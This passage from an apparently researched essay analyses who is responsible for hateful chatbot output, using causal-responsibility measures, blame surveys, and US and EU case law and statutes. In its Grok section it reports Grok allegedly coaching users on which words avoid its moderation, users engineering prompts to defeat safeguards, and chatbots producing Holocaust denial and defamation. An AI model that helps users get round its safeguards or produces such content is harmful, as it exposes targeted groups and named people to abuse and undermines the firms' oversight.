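Since no stage fully determines the output, a measure for comparing causes that work together is useful. Chockler and Halpern propose a simple one in *Responsibility and Blame*. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. The degree is 0 if the factor wasn't a cause.

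Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter could reverse the result, so *k* is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

Suppose a chatbot produces hate only if its training data are toxic, it has no filter, and either its instructions are loose or the user provokes it. Suppose also that all four conditions are met.

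| Factor | What else would have to change first | *k* | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic data | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| No filter | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Loose instructions | The user doesn't provoke it | 1 | 1/2 |
| User's provocation | The instructions are strict | 1 | 1/2 |

Clean data or a filter alone would have prevented the hateful output. Strict instructions would have prevented it only if the user had also not provoked the chatbot, because either the provocation or the lack of strict instructions was enough. The scores add up to 3 because each measures how close a factor came to being decisive, not its share of a fixed total.

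The degrees of responsibility also change with the case. If the user asks an ordinary question, provocation plays no part, and the responsibility of the loose instructions rises to 1. If the instructions are strict and the user provokes the chatbot, the user's responsibility rises to 1. A malicious user therefore bears more of the responsibility when the firm is careful.

Only people and organizations can be sued, so the next step is to group the factors by who controls them. Suppose the developer chose the data, and the retailer wrote the instructions and could have added a filter. If each party can change everything under its control, the developer and the retailer each score 1 and the user scores 1/2. If one firm is both developer and owner, it scores 1 and the user still scores 1/2. The firm missed three chances to prevent the hateful output, but its score is no higher than if it had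 missed one. If the model was downloaded, the developer still scores 1 for choosing the data, although it can no longer do anything about them. The retailer also scores 1, and it could now replace the model too.

Grouping a party's choices can distort blame scores, much as the list of parties can in blame experiments. Suppose an analyst describes the retailer as either "careless" (loose instructions and no filter) or "careful" (strict instructions and a filter). Whatever the user does, the chatbot then produces hate if the retailer is careless and doesn't if it is careful. Because the user's provocation makes no difference, the user's score falls from 1/2 to 0, though nothing about the event has changed. To capture the user's part, the analyst has to allow for a retailer with strict instructions but no filter.

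The example also treats each factor as all-or-nothing, which the experiments contradict. Li and colleagues' cleaner model still produced toxic text, and every filter that Hartmann and colleagues tested missed some hate. So "clean data would have prevented it" can only mean that clean data would have made the output less likely.

Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the average responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew before acting. Suppose the retailer has loose instructions and no filter, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the model learned from toxic data. Its responsibility for omitting the filter is 1 if the model did learn from toxic data and 0 if it didn't, so its degree of blame is 0.05. If a routine test would have revealed the problem, a critic can say that the retailer ought to have known, and its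 degree of blame given that knowledge is 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented danger.

There is some evidence that people think this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports that a version of the measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within groups better than two simpler models did. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) later refined the underlying definition of a cause to account for what is normal, which Hart and Honoré had noticed in everyday talk about causes. The measure omits intentions by design, so someone testing a chatbot's safeguards and a bigot who types the same words get the same score. It can help compare how much control each party had, but most people would want to know more before blaming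 anyone.

### Where blame and control agree

The table compares how much people typically blame each party with what that party could do about a hateful reply. The blame figures cover different harms and use different scales, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. "Bank stories" are stories in which an AI system steals money, and "the poll" is YouGov's poll about wrong answers from a company's chatbot.

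| Party | Typical blame | Ability to prevent | Foresight | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Seldom named; perhaps one person in ten when the subject is bias | None | None | Falls on whoever selects the text |
| Developer | About 80 out of 100 in the bank stories; 26% in the poll | High before release; afterwards depends on whether others hold copies | Good for overall rates, poor for a single reply | High for retraining, lower for testing and fine-tuning |
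| Owner | 54% in the poll; slightly less than developers in the robot experiments | High with a reply filter; varies for instructions | Good if it tests its own chatbot | Often under $1,000 per million replies, plus false alarms |
| User who provokes | About 90 out of 100 in the bank stories | Can hold back, but others may not | High about the aim, limited about the result | Almost none |
| User with an ordinary question | 3% in the poll; 28 to 50 in the bank stories | None, short of not using the chatbot | None | Loss of the service |
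| Machine | 8% of a fixed total in one study; 47 to 79 when rated separately in the bank stories | Only what the firms have built in | None of its own that a firm could rely on | Falls on the firms |

Blame matches control best for ordinary users, who can prevent almost no hateful output and whom very few people in the poll blamed. Users received more blame in the bank stories, where the request was riskier. People are also right to keep blaming a developer that was warned, since a developer can foresee problems by testing, and no later party can redo its choices about data.

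It is also reasonable that people so rarely blame the data, as long as they don't overlook those who chose it or, given Li and colleagues' results, those who decided that the model needed no further treatment.

The clearest mismatch between blame and control concerns the chatbot itself. When people rate each party on a separate scale, they sometimes blame the chatbot nearly as much as its developer, even though firms decide which safeguards it has. A chatbot's refusal may look like its own decision, but how often it refuses depends on its training, instructions and filters. Blaming the chatbot does no harm if people also blame the firms. It is a problem when people blame only the chatbot, or shift blame to a user or victim who had less control.

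People also seem to blame a malicious user more than control alone would justify. In the four-factor case, the user's score is half that of either firm, but participants in the bank stories rated the malicious user above the developer. This extra blame isn't necessarily a mistake, because the score leaves out intent, which is a good reason to blame someone. But it means a firm can direct anger at a malicious user whom a cheap filter would have stopped.

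Developers and owners are harder to rank. Participants in the robot experiments blamed developers slightly more, which may be wrong for a rented chatbot, because the retailer can check every reply before a customer sees it. The poll results fit this better, but respondents can't have had hate filtering in mind, because the poll was about wrong answers, which a hate filter would not stop.

The evidence on control is too limited to say which firm could usually do more. None of these experiments varied the data, the fine-tuning, the instructions and the filter on the same commercial chatbot, so their effects can't be ranked. The filters' error rates were measured on comments and test sentences, which look quite different from a shop's replies. These studies also don't estimate the cost of retraining a large model to remove hate, so the developer's costs are the least certain entry in the table.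 A developer could supply most of the missing figures by switching off its safeguards one at a time on a private copy and counting the hateful replies, much as xAI says it did with Grok.

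## How courts and legislators assign responsibility

In the United States, the drivers insulted by the slur in the parcel case might have no claim against the developer or the retailer, even though either could have kept it from reaching the shopper. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech, and courts apply it to private lawsuits as well as to prosecutions. The narrow exceptions include true threats and speech that is both meant and likely to cause imminent violence. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), which concerned a federal ban on disparaging trademarks, the Supreme Court refused to add an exception for speech that demeans people by race. Someone harmed by a chatbot's hateful reply therefore usually has to prove a legal wrong other than the hateful speech itself.

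### What an insulted person could claim

A defamation claim requires a false statement about an identifiable person. The statement that drivers from a certain ethnic group steal parcels concerns thousands of people, and American courts rarely let one member of so large a group sue. A driver named by the chatbot would have a much better case. Harassment law usually concerns repeated or severe conduct towards a particular person, so it fits Grok's violent stories about Will Stancil better than one remark about drivers. A deception claim concerns what the firm told customers about its chatbot, so the hateful words matter only as evidence that the firm misled them. A product liability claim concerns a defect in the design and usually requires an injury more tangible than offence.

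Under European law, the words themselves can be a crime. An EU decision of 2008 requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, along with some kinds of genocide denial. It covers only intentional conduct. A user who asks a chatbot for such incitement and posts it fits the definition. A company can also be liable if a senior person commits the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision lets a subordinate do so. In the parcel case, nobody intended the slur and only one shopper saw it, so it may be that nobody is liable under European criminal law either.

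A criminal investigation involving Grok may test this in France, where Holocaust denial is a crime. In November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Paris prosecutors, who were already investigating X, widened their inquiry to cover Holocaust denial and later sexual deepfakes. They searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he didn't attend.

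*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter, so no one can sue a chatbot in those places. In 2024 Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea and made the airline pay. Lawmakers could complicate this. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal form that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms (Claims Journal, 2026).

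### Negligence, defective products and the but-for test

To win a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law recognises. The claimant can sue anyone in the chain for negligence, including a user. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Strict liability applies to the businesses that make and sell the product, and can also apply to the maker of a defective part.

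For both kinds of claim, courts normally apply the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that it probably would not have. Suppose the retailer ran no filter, and the best available one was Amazon's. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, that filter caught 92% of explicit hate but only 48% of implicit hate. On those figures, the missing filter would be a but-for cause of a slur but not of a veiled insult, although the retailer was equally careless in both cases.

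The test also fails when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, like the loose instructions and the user's provocation in the earlier four-factor example. If courts applied the test literally, the retailer and the user could each avoid responsibility by blaming the other. Courts have long made an exception for such cases. The usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

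On its own, the but-for test would also include far too many people, even the shopper. Courts exclude most of them by asking whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what the person did. If a user deliberately provokes a chatbot, the firm may not be liable for what follows, but it probably still is if it should have guarded against that kind of provocation.

### Section 230 and who supplied the words

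Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue X over a human user's post. The law doesn't protect a party that helped create the information.

A chatbot composes its replies, so the firm behind it will struggle to argue that someone else provided them. But *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide published in August by the law firm Crowell & Moring, said courts had not yet settled the question. One federal court in California found that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the same court let claims go forward over Meta's AI tools for improving advertisements, because Meta might have contributed enough to count as a creator. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*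 (2026) points out that the *Bouck* ruling came at an early stage and doesn't bind other courts.

The rule could give odd results when applied to hateful text. Microsoft would have had its best defence for the tweets that users dictated to Tay word for word, and a much weaker one for those Tay composed. A retailer that rents a model might argue that the developer's model provided a slur, although the retailer's instructions would weaken that argument. Because the law also protects users, someone who reposts a chatbot's false accusation may be safe from liability, while someone who prompted it may not be.

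The table summarises whom the main American rules could reach. Several entries are predictions, because courts have decided so few chatbot cases.

| Rule | Data supplier | Developer | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Unlikely, since it can seldom foresee the use | Yes, for foreseeable risks it could control | Yes, for its instructions and filters | Yes, for harm to others |
| Product liability | Unclear | As maker of the product or of a part | If it supplies the finished product | No |
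| Defamation | For what it publishes itself | If a court treats it as a publisher | The same | If the user repeats the statement |
| Consumer protection | Rarely | For misleading claims about safety | The same | No |
| Section 230 as a defence | Strong for hosting other people's text | Weak when the model composes the text | Untested for a rented model | Possible for a simple repost |

### The Character.AI ruling

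The fullest American ruling on a chatbot's words is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the court made no findings about what the defendants did.

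The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they argued in their motion that the chatbot's words fell into no unprotected category, such as incitement, and that users had a right to receive them. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

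If other courts agreed, the main American obstacle to suing over a hateful reply would shrink considerably, but the point is far from settled. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that courts have dismissed similar claims against other media for decades. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that he thought the new technology had confused the judge.

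The judge's treatment of product liability is less helpful to someone whom a chatbot insults. She held that the app was a product where the claims arose from design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions. Because a slur is an expression, a claimant would have to base the case on something like a missing filter, and a court might decide that the complaint was still about words. The ruling leaves some room for such a claim, because the judge also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

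On negligence, she relied on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, has a duty to take precautions. Foresight and control are also central to Alicke's account of blame, so a court and ordinary observers would look for much the same facts here.

The ruling on Google matters most when the developer and the owner are different firms. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. The judge accepted that Google could still be liable as the maker of a component if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if Google took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property, and had supplied computing services that the product couldn't exist without. Google would not have been liable as a component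 maker merely because Character.AI used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly.

By the same reasoning, a developer that rents a general model to a retailer and never sees the retailer's chatbot hasn't taken part in building it. The drivers' lawyers would need to show that the model was defective before the retailer received it, for example with tests in which it produced slurs when given harmless instructions.

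No higher court reviewed any of this. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. The settlements left open who was at fault and how the firms would share the cost.

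### Defamation by chatbot

The court cases closest to hateful text are about defamation. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. Google argued that he hadn't shown that anyone believed the statements, or that Google had acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

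Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. His evidence is the chatbot's own output, which is weak evidence of a developer's intentions because a chatbot can generate a false account of its programming as easily as a false accusation of a crime. The judge called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence, Claims Journal reported. Google's training records and internal messages would be far better evidence, and the ruling may allow Starbuck to see some of them.

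A Georgia court had decided a similar case the other way in May 2025, at a later stage and with evidence to consider. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken its output as fact. It also found that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce errors showed the company had been neither negligent nor malicious. Similar work could help a careful developer in a case about hate, but warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes probably wouldn't, since they don't make a slur less insulting.

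### The Grok image cases

Much of the current litigation about chatbots concerns images. Around the end of 2025, X users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. Lawsuits followed against xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The company, which is both Grok's developer and its owner, defends itself by arguing that its users are responsible.

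Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI in London's High Court on 3 June 2026 for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. The case concerns images that included a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first prominent British test of a developer's direct liability for what its tool generates. Asato alleges that the way xAI designed and trained Grok made the images possible, so her claim concerns choices made before any user typed a request.

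Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reported the company's defence on 20 November. The company argues that the images still online revealed nothing private because reasonable viewers would see that they were fictitious. It also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content" of users' prompts. Asato answers that the company admits building the model, rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from its own account. If the court agrees with her account, the user will look less like the sole creator of the images and more like someone who requested them from the company.

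xAI has also sued a user. On 14 July 2026 it filed a case in a federal court in Texas against a South Carolina man, alleging that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this is thought to be the first such case by an AI company. The company says he engineered his prompts to defeat its safeguards. If that's true, he resembles the Henry Brown who ordered the bank theft, and most people would put much of the blame on him. But a contract binds only the firm and its user. A win for xAI would not decide whether the children in such images can also sue the company.

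Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to promote Grok, and that Grok told users which words to avoid so they wouldn't trigger its moderation. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports that X's safety team, without mentioning the lawsuits, blamed people who were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". If Virginia can prove that Grok helped users do this, that defence will be much weaker. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature".

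Virginia and Oregon mostly avoid the question of who made the images. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unfair practice. The penalties run up to $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a violation. Ten violations would then cost at most $250,000, so a court order to change the product might matter more to the company than the fine.

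Both complaints name SpaceX, X and two of the renamed xAI companies as defendants. Baltimore's March 2026 lawsuit, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), also names the developer, the social network and the parent company. A claimant who sues every firm in the group does not have to work out at the start which firm made which decision.

### From images to hateful text

Asato's privacy claim would do little for the insulted drivers, because a slur against an ethnic group reveals nothing about any one of them. In the image cases, some laws also apply to the images themselves. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and a 2025 US federal law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. The United States has no comparable law covering racist text.

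The deception claims are the ones that apply best to hateful text. If a firm promises that its chatbot blocks hate speech and knows that it doesn't, a state can sue over the promise, whether or not the hate speech is lawful. But a firm can avoid such a claim by promising nothing. Oregon also argues that inadequate safeguards are unfair in themselves. That argument doesn't depend on a promise, though for hateful text it would face a direct First Amendment objection.

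xAI's claim against its user carries over too. The First Amendment restricts governments and courts, and a private firm may forbid lawful slurs in its terms of service and close the accounts of people who ask for them. It would find damages harder to obtain, since it would have to prove what the slurs had cost it.

Evidence that a firm was warned would be useful in almost any of these cases. In *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a complaint published by the law firm Sanford Heisler, a former employee alleges that he repeatedly told xAI that its neglect of safety would lead to unlawful acts, including "fomenting discrimination". The complaint cites Grok's displays of "online hatred and vitriol" as proof that he was right. These are one side's allegations, but if a court accepted them, xAI could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the risk.

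### European rules for makers and owners

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It will apply to products that go on the market after that date and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person won't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

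Under the directive, the developer can be liable as the manufacturer, and makers of components can also be liable. The owner could also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product or presents it under its own name, so a retailer that fine-tunes a rented model and calls the result its own assistant risks being treated as one. It is less clear whether a seller of training text counts as a component maker, because the directive covers intangible components but its preamble states that information is not a product.

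The directive's main limit for hateful text is that it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but discrimination and invasion of privacy don't count by themselves. An insulted driver might have a claim if he could prove that the chatbot caused him to become clinically depressed, but not if he was only humiliated.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue a firm for carelessness by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that the firm's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

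The EU's AI Act assigns duties but doesn't give victims compensation. It distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system in its work. People who use a system privately are neither. Providers and deployers roughly match developers and owners, but a retailer that builds its own chatbot on a rented model may be the chatbot's provider, while the developer is the model's provider. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Deployers have the heaviest duties when they use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, which seldom include a shop's chatbot.

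Large social networks have further duties under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's images on X in January 2026 and that it could lead to a fine of up to 6% of global annual revenue. Because illegal content includes speech that European countries ban as incitement, the same duties could cover hateful posts by Grok. They would not cover a retailer whose chatbot answers customers privately on its own website.

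### American legislation

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, told Reuters that the states had stepped in because of "the absence of federal action". In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers, and sometimes deployers, in federal court. A House Democrat has since circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A Senate committee has also approved four proposals to protect children online, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

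Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that a Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. The override could cut back existing law, but the Virginia and Oregon cases rely on general consumer protection laws, so its effect on similar lawsuits would depend on how Congress worded it.

Some states have written rules for AI firms. Colorado's AI Act, as it stood in April 2026, required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to tell deployers how they test for bias. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* explains that the act covered systems used for important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It would not cover a chatbot that used a slur in a reply about a late parcel. xAI sued that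 month to stop the act, calling it an attempt to embed the state's preferred views in AI systems, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). A law requiring developers to prevent hateful replies would invite a stronger version of this objection, because it would regulate what a chatbot may say.

California regulates training data more directly, by requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used. xAI argued that the law violated its free speech and exposed its trade secrets, but a judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, The American Bazaar reported. The law doesn't make anyone pay for hateful output or remove hateful pages. But the summaries could help a claimant show which text a developer chose to use, which outsiders could only guess after Grok's antisemitic posts.

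## What the findings imply for liability and accountability rules

Courts have decided so few chatbot cases that legislators can still choose who should pay when several parties contributed to a harm. They could make each party pay roughly in proportion to how much people blame it. Or they could require payment from whichever party could have prevented the harm most cheaply, regardless of how much people blame it.

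### The case for following public judgment

Robinson and Darley argue in *The Utility of Desert* that criminal law controls crime better when people think it does justice, so punishments that depart from what the community thinks offenders deserve weaken it. *The Disutility of Injustice* reports studies suggesting that such departures reduce cooperation and compliance. Liability law also needs cooperation, for example from witnesses and jurors. But a firm deciding whether to buy a filter probably thinks more about its likely costs than about the moral standing of the courts, so the argument is weaker for liability law than for criminal law.

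Before jurors hold a firm liable, they usually have to find that its conduct was a "proximate" cause of the harm, meaning one closely enough connected to it. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes an old dispute between formalists, who think the term means the same as "cause" in ordinary speech, and realists, who think it disguises a judgment about who ought to be responsible. In the experiment with the receptionist's pens, people rated a forbidden act as more of a cause than a permitted one, which suggests that both sides are partly right. If everyday judgments about causes already include views about what people should do, jurors who rely on common sense may come close to what the legal test requires.

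The public is also more willing to impose liability without fault than many lawyers are. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies about accidents between strangers, in which many participants held people liable who had not been careless. Their judgments depended on whether the activity was unusual, whether it was in an inappropriate place, whether the victim had imposed a similar risk in return, and whether the defendant was acting for business or for pleasure. When a private individual did something normal in a normal place, most participants imposed no liability.

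A retailer runs its chatbot for business and exposes drivers to the risk of being insulted, but the drivers pose no comparable risk to the retailer. Many people might therefore want the retailer to pay for a slur even if it had been careful. This imbalance could also explain how profit affects judgments of owners, although it isn't among the nine factors in blame.

The percentages of blame people assign depend heavily on how researchers ask. Dana's ranking of the retailer and the developer reversed when the answer format changed, and some mock jurors moved the machine's fault to the victim. A legislature that wrote such percentages into law would also adopt the questionnaire's list of parties. Broader judgments are more stable, and legislators can respect them without copying the percentages. In most studies, people want firms to answer for their chatbots, and they blame a malicious user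 far more than one who asked an innocent question.

### The case for the cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should aim to minimise the costs of accidents. He and Jon Hirschoff developed a test based on this idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972).

Calabresi and Hirschoff were responding to the Hand test for negligence, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under that test, a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A court has to estimate all three numbers. Calabresi and Hirschoff would instead have the court decide only which party was best placed to compare these costs and act on the result. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", bears the loss, which gives it a reason to take every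 precaution that is worth its cost and skip the others.

In the parcel case, this excludes the shopper and probably the strangers whose sentences ended up in the training data. Days after Tay's failure, Scherer (2016) explained in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* why blaming an AI's sources of information would work badly. It may be impossible to find out where the system learned something, and thousands of people may each have contributed a little, some without knowing that a machine was learning from them. Scherer expected the law to give developers a duty to protect their systems from corruption by these sources.

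Critics doubt that courts can identify who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo argued that judges cannot do this reliably because technology changes too fast and social costs are too hard to measure. Chatbots seem to confirm this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single party in the supply chain knows how the whole system works, and no public experiment has compared the main safeguards on one commercial chatbot. Rizzo preferred to hold defendants liable for the harm they cause, even if they behaved reasonably, but a court must still decide how to divide the loss when a developer, an owner and a user all helped cause it.

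Other critics object on grounds of justice. Sanders and colleagues discuss the legal theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who hold that torts, the civil wrongs for which people sue, really are wrongs. On this view, damages repair what a wrongdoer did to a victim, and someone who could have prevented a harm cheaply hasn't necessarily wronged anyone. If a bigot spends an hour getting past a retailer's reasonable safeguards, it seems unfair for the retailer to pay everything and the bigot nothing. The person who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost could even be the victim.

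In ordinary cases the two approaches conflict less than this suggests. In *Thinking Like (Law-And-) Economists* (2019), 611 Americans rated the fairness of court rulings in short cases. They thought it fairer to hold someone liable for carelessness when the precaution was cheaper or would have done more good. They also thought strict liability for a product was fairer when the company could have anticipated the accident. These results suggest that many people would accept a rule based on whether the harm was cheap to prevent and could have been foreseen, though they don't show that the participants reasoned like economists.

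### What Joo's percentages would do to a company

Suppose a company's chatbot is expected to cause 1,000,000 of harm a year, for example by falsely accusing named people. Only the company can prevent this, and doing so would cost 600,000. Prevention is worthwhile because it saves 400,000 overall.

Now suppose each party pays only its own share of the damages, and a jury divides fault as participants did in Joo's first study. The company's 34.8% comes to about 350,000, which is less than 600,000, so the company does nothing. The programmer owes about 405,000, which few individuals could pay. No one would pay the machine's 7.8%, or about 78,000, so the victims would lose that sum even if everyone else paid in full.

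An alternative is joint and several liability, which lets victims collect all their damages from any one liable party. That party can then demand contributions from the others. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for firms and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause harm that can't be divided. The table shows what the company would expect to pay under several rules if it did nothing.

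| Rule | Company's expected cost | Does it pay 600,000 for prevention? |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its own share | 348,000 | No |
| The same, but the company also pays its programmers' share | 753,000 | Yes |
| Full liability, then the programmer and government contribute their shares | 426,000 | No |
| Full liability, but nobody else can pay | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Full liability, with contributions based on ability to prevent the harm | 1,000,000 | Yes |

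Full liability protects the victims in the last three rows, but it doesn't always change the company's decision. If the company could recover the programmer's and the government's shares, it would bear only its own share and the machine's, and would still find it cheaper to let the harm happen. How contribution shares are set therefore matters as much as the victims' right to full payment. In this example nobody else could have prevented the harm, so if contributions were based on control, the company would pay the full amount.

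The second row applies if the programmers work for the company, since employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and because the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, the employer was liable for the victim's full loss. They note that courts could treat an AI system like an employee in this respect, so that a firm could not avoid liability by replacing staff with software. The firm would then also be liable for the machine's 7.8% share.

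Joint and several liability helps victims less when jurors shift an AI's fault onto them, because in most places a victim's own share of fault reduces the award. Mock jurors assigned the AI some fault in 97 judgments, and in 23 of those they later moved part of it to the victim but not to the user. One juror instead assigned the AI's percentage to its maker, reasoning that "if a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

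Jurors who know that a small amount of fault can make a rich firm pay everything might exaggerate its fault to help the victim. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the last stage of their experiment, where a calculator showed jurors the money that would follow from their percentages. Some jurors learned of a rule under which crossing a threshold of fault had a large effect on payment. They changed their percentages enough to cross it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 by jurors who had not learned of the rule. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to let the victim recover money, and gave almost the same reasons as before. This seems rare, though real jurors who meet a real victim might do it more often.

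### Harm that nobody reports

Even full liability fails to deter a company if victims never sue over much of the harm. The drivers in the parcel case will probably never see what the chatbot told the shopper. If victims discover and sue over only half of the 1,000,000 in harm, the company expects to pay 500,000 and again does nothing. The standard economic remedy is to double the damages in the cases victims do bring.

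People dislike raising penalties to make up for harms that go undetected. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade gave participants injury cases that differed only in how likely the wrongdoer was to be caught. That likelihood did not affect the punitive damages participants awarded. In a second study, large majorities rejected policies that would raise penalties when detection was unlikely and lower them when it was likely. *Thinking Like (Law-And-) Economists* likewise found that punitive damages did not seem fairer when they made up for earlier accidents that had gone undetected.

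Public judgment differs from what deterrence requires. It may be easier to uncover harm than to persuade jurors to multiply damages. If firms had to keep and check samples of their chatbots' replies, more harm would be found, and ordinary damages would deter more.

### Small retailers and free models

Joint and several liability is hardest on a firm that is slightly at fault and can still pay. Suppose a small retailer bears 10% of the fault for a loss of 1,000,000, and the developer, which bears the other 90%, is bankrupt. If each party pays only its own share, the retailer owes 100,000 and the victims lose 900,000. Under joint and several liability, the retailer owes the full 1,000,000 and can't recover any of it from the developer. The developer's share falls on either the victims or the retailer, and neither did much to deserve it.

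Some American states compromise by making a defendant liable for the full damages only if it bears more than half of the fault. That would protect the small retailer, but it would also protect the company in the main example. The company's 34.8% share is well below the threshold unless its programmers' share counts as its own. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could slow innovation by small firms, but think better prevention and insurance would justify this. The argument is more convincing for firms that can buy affordable insurance.

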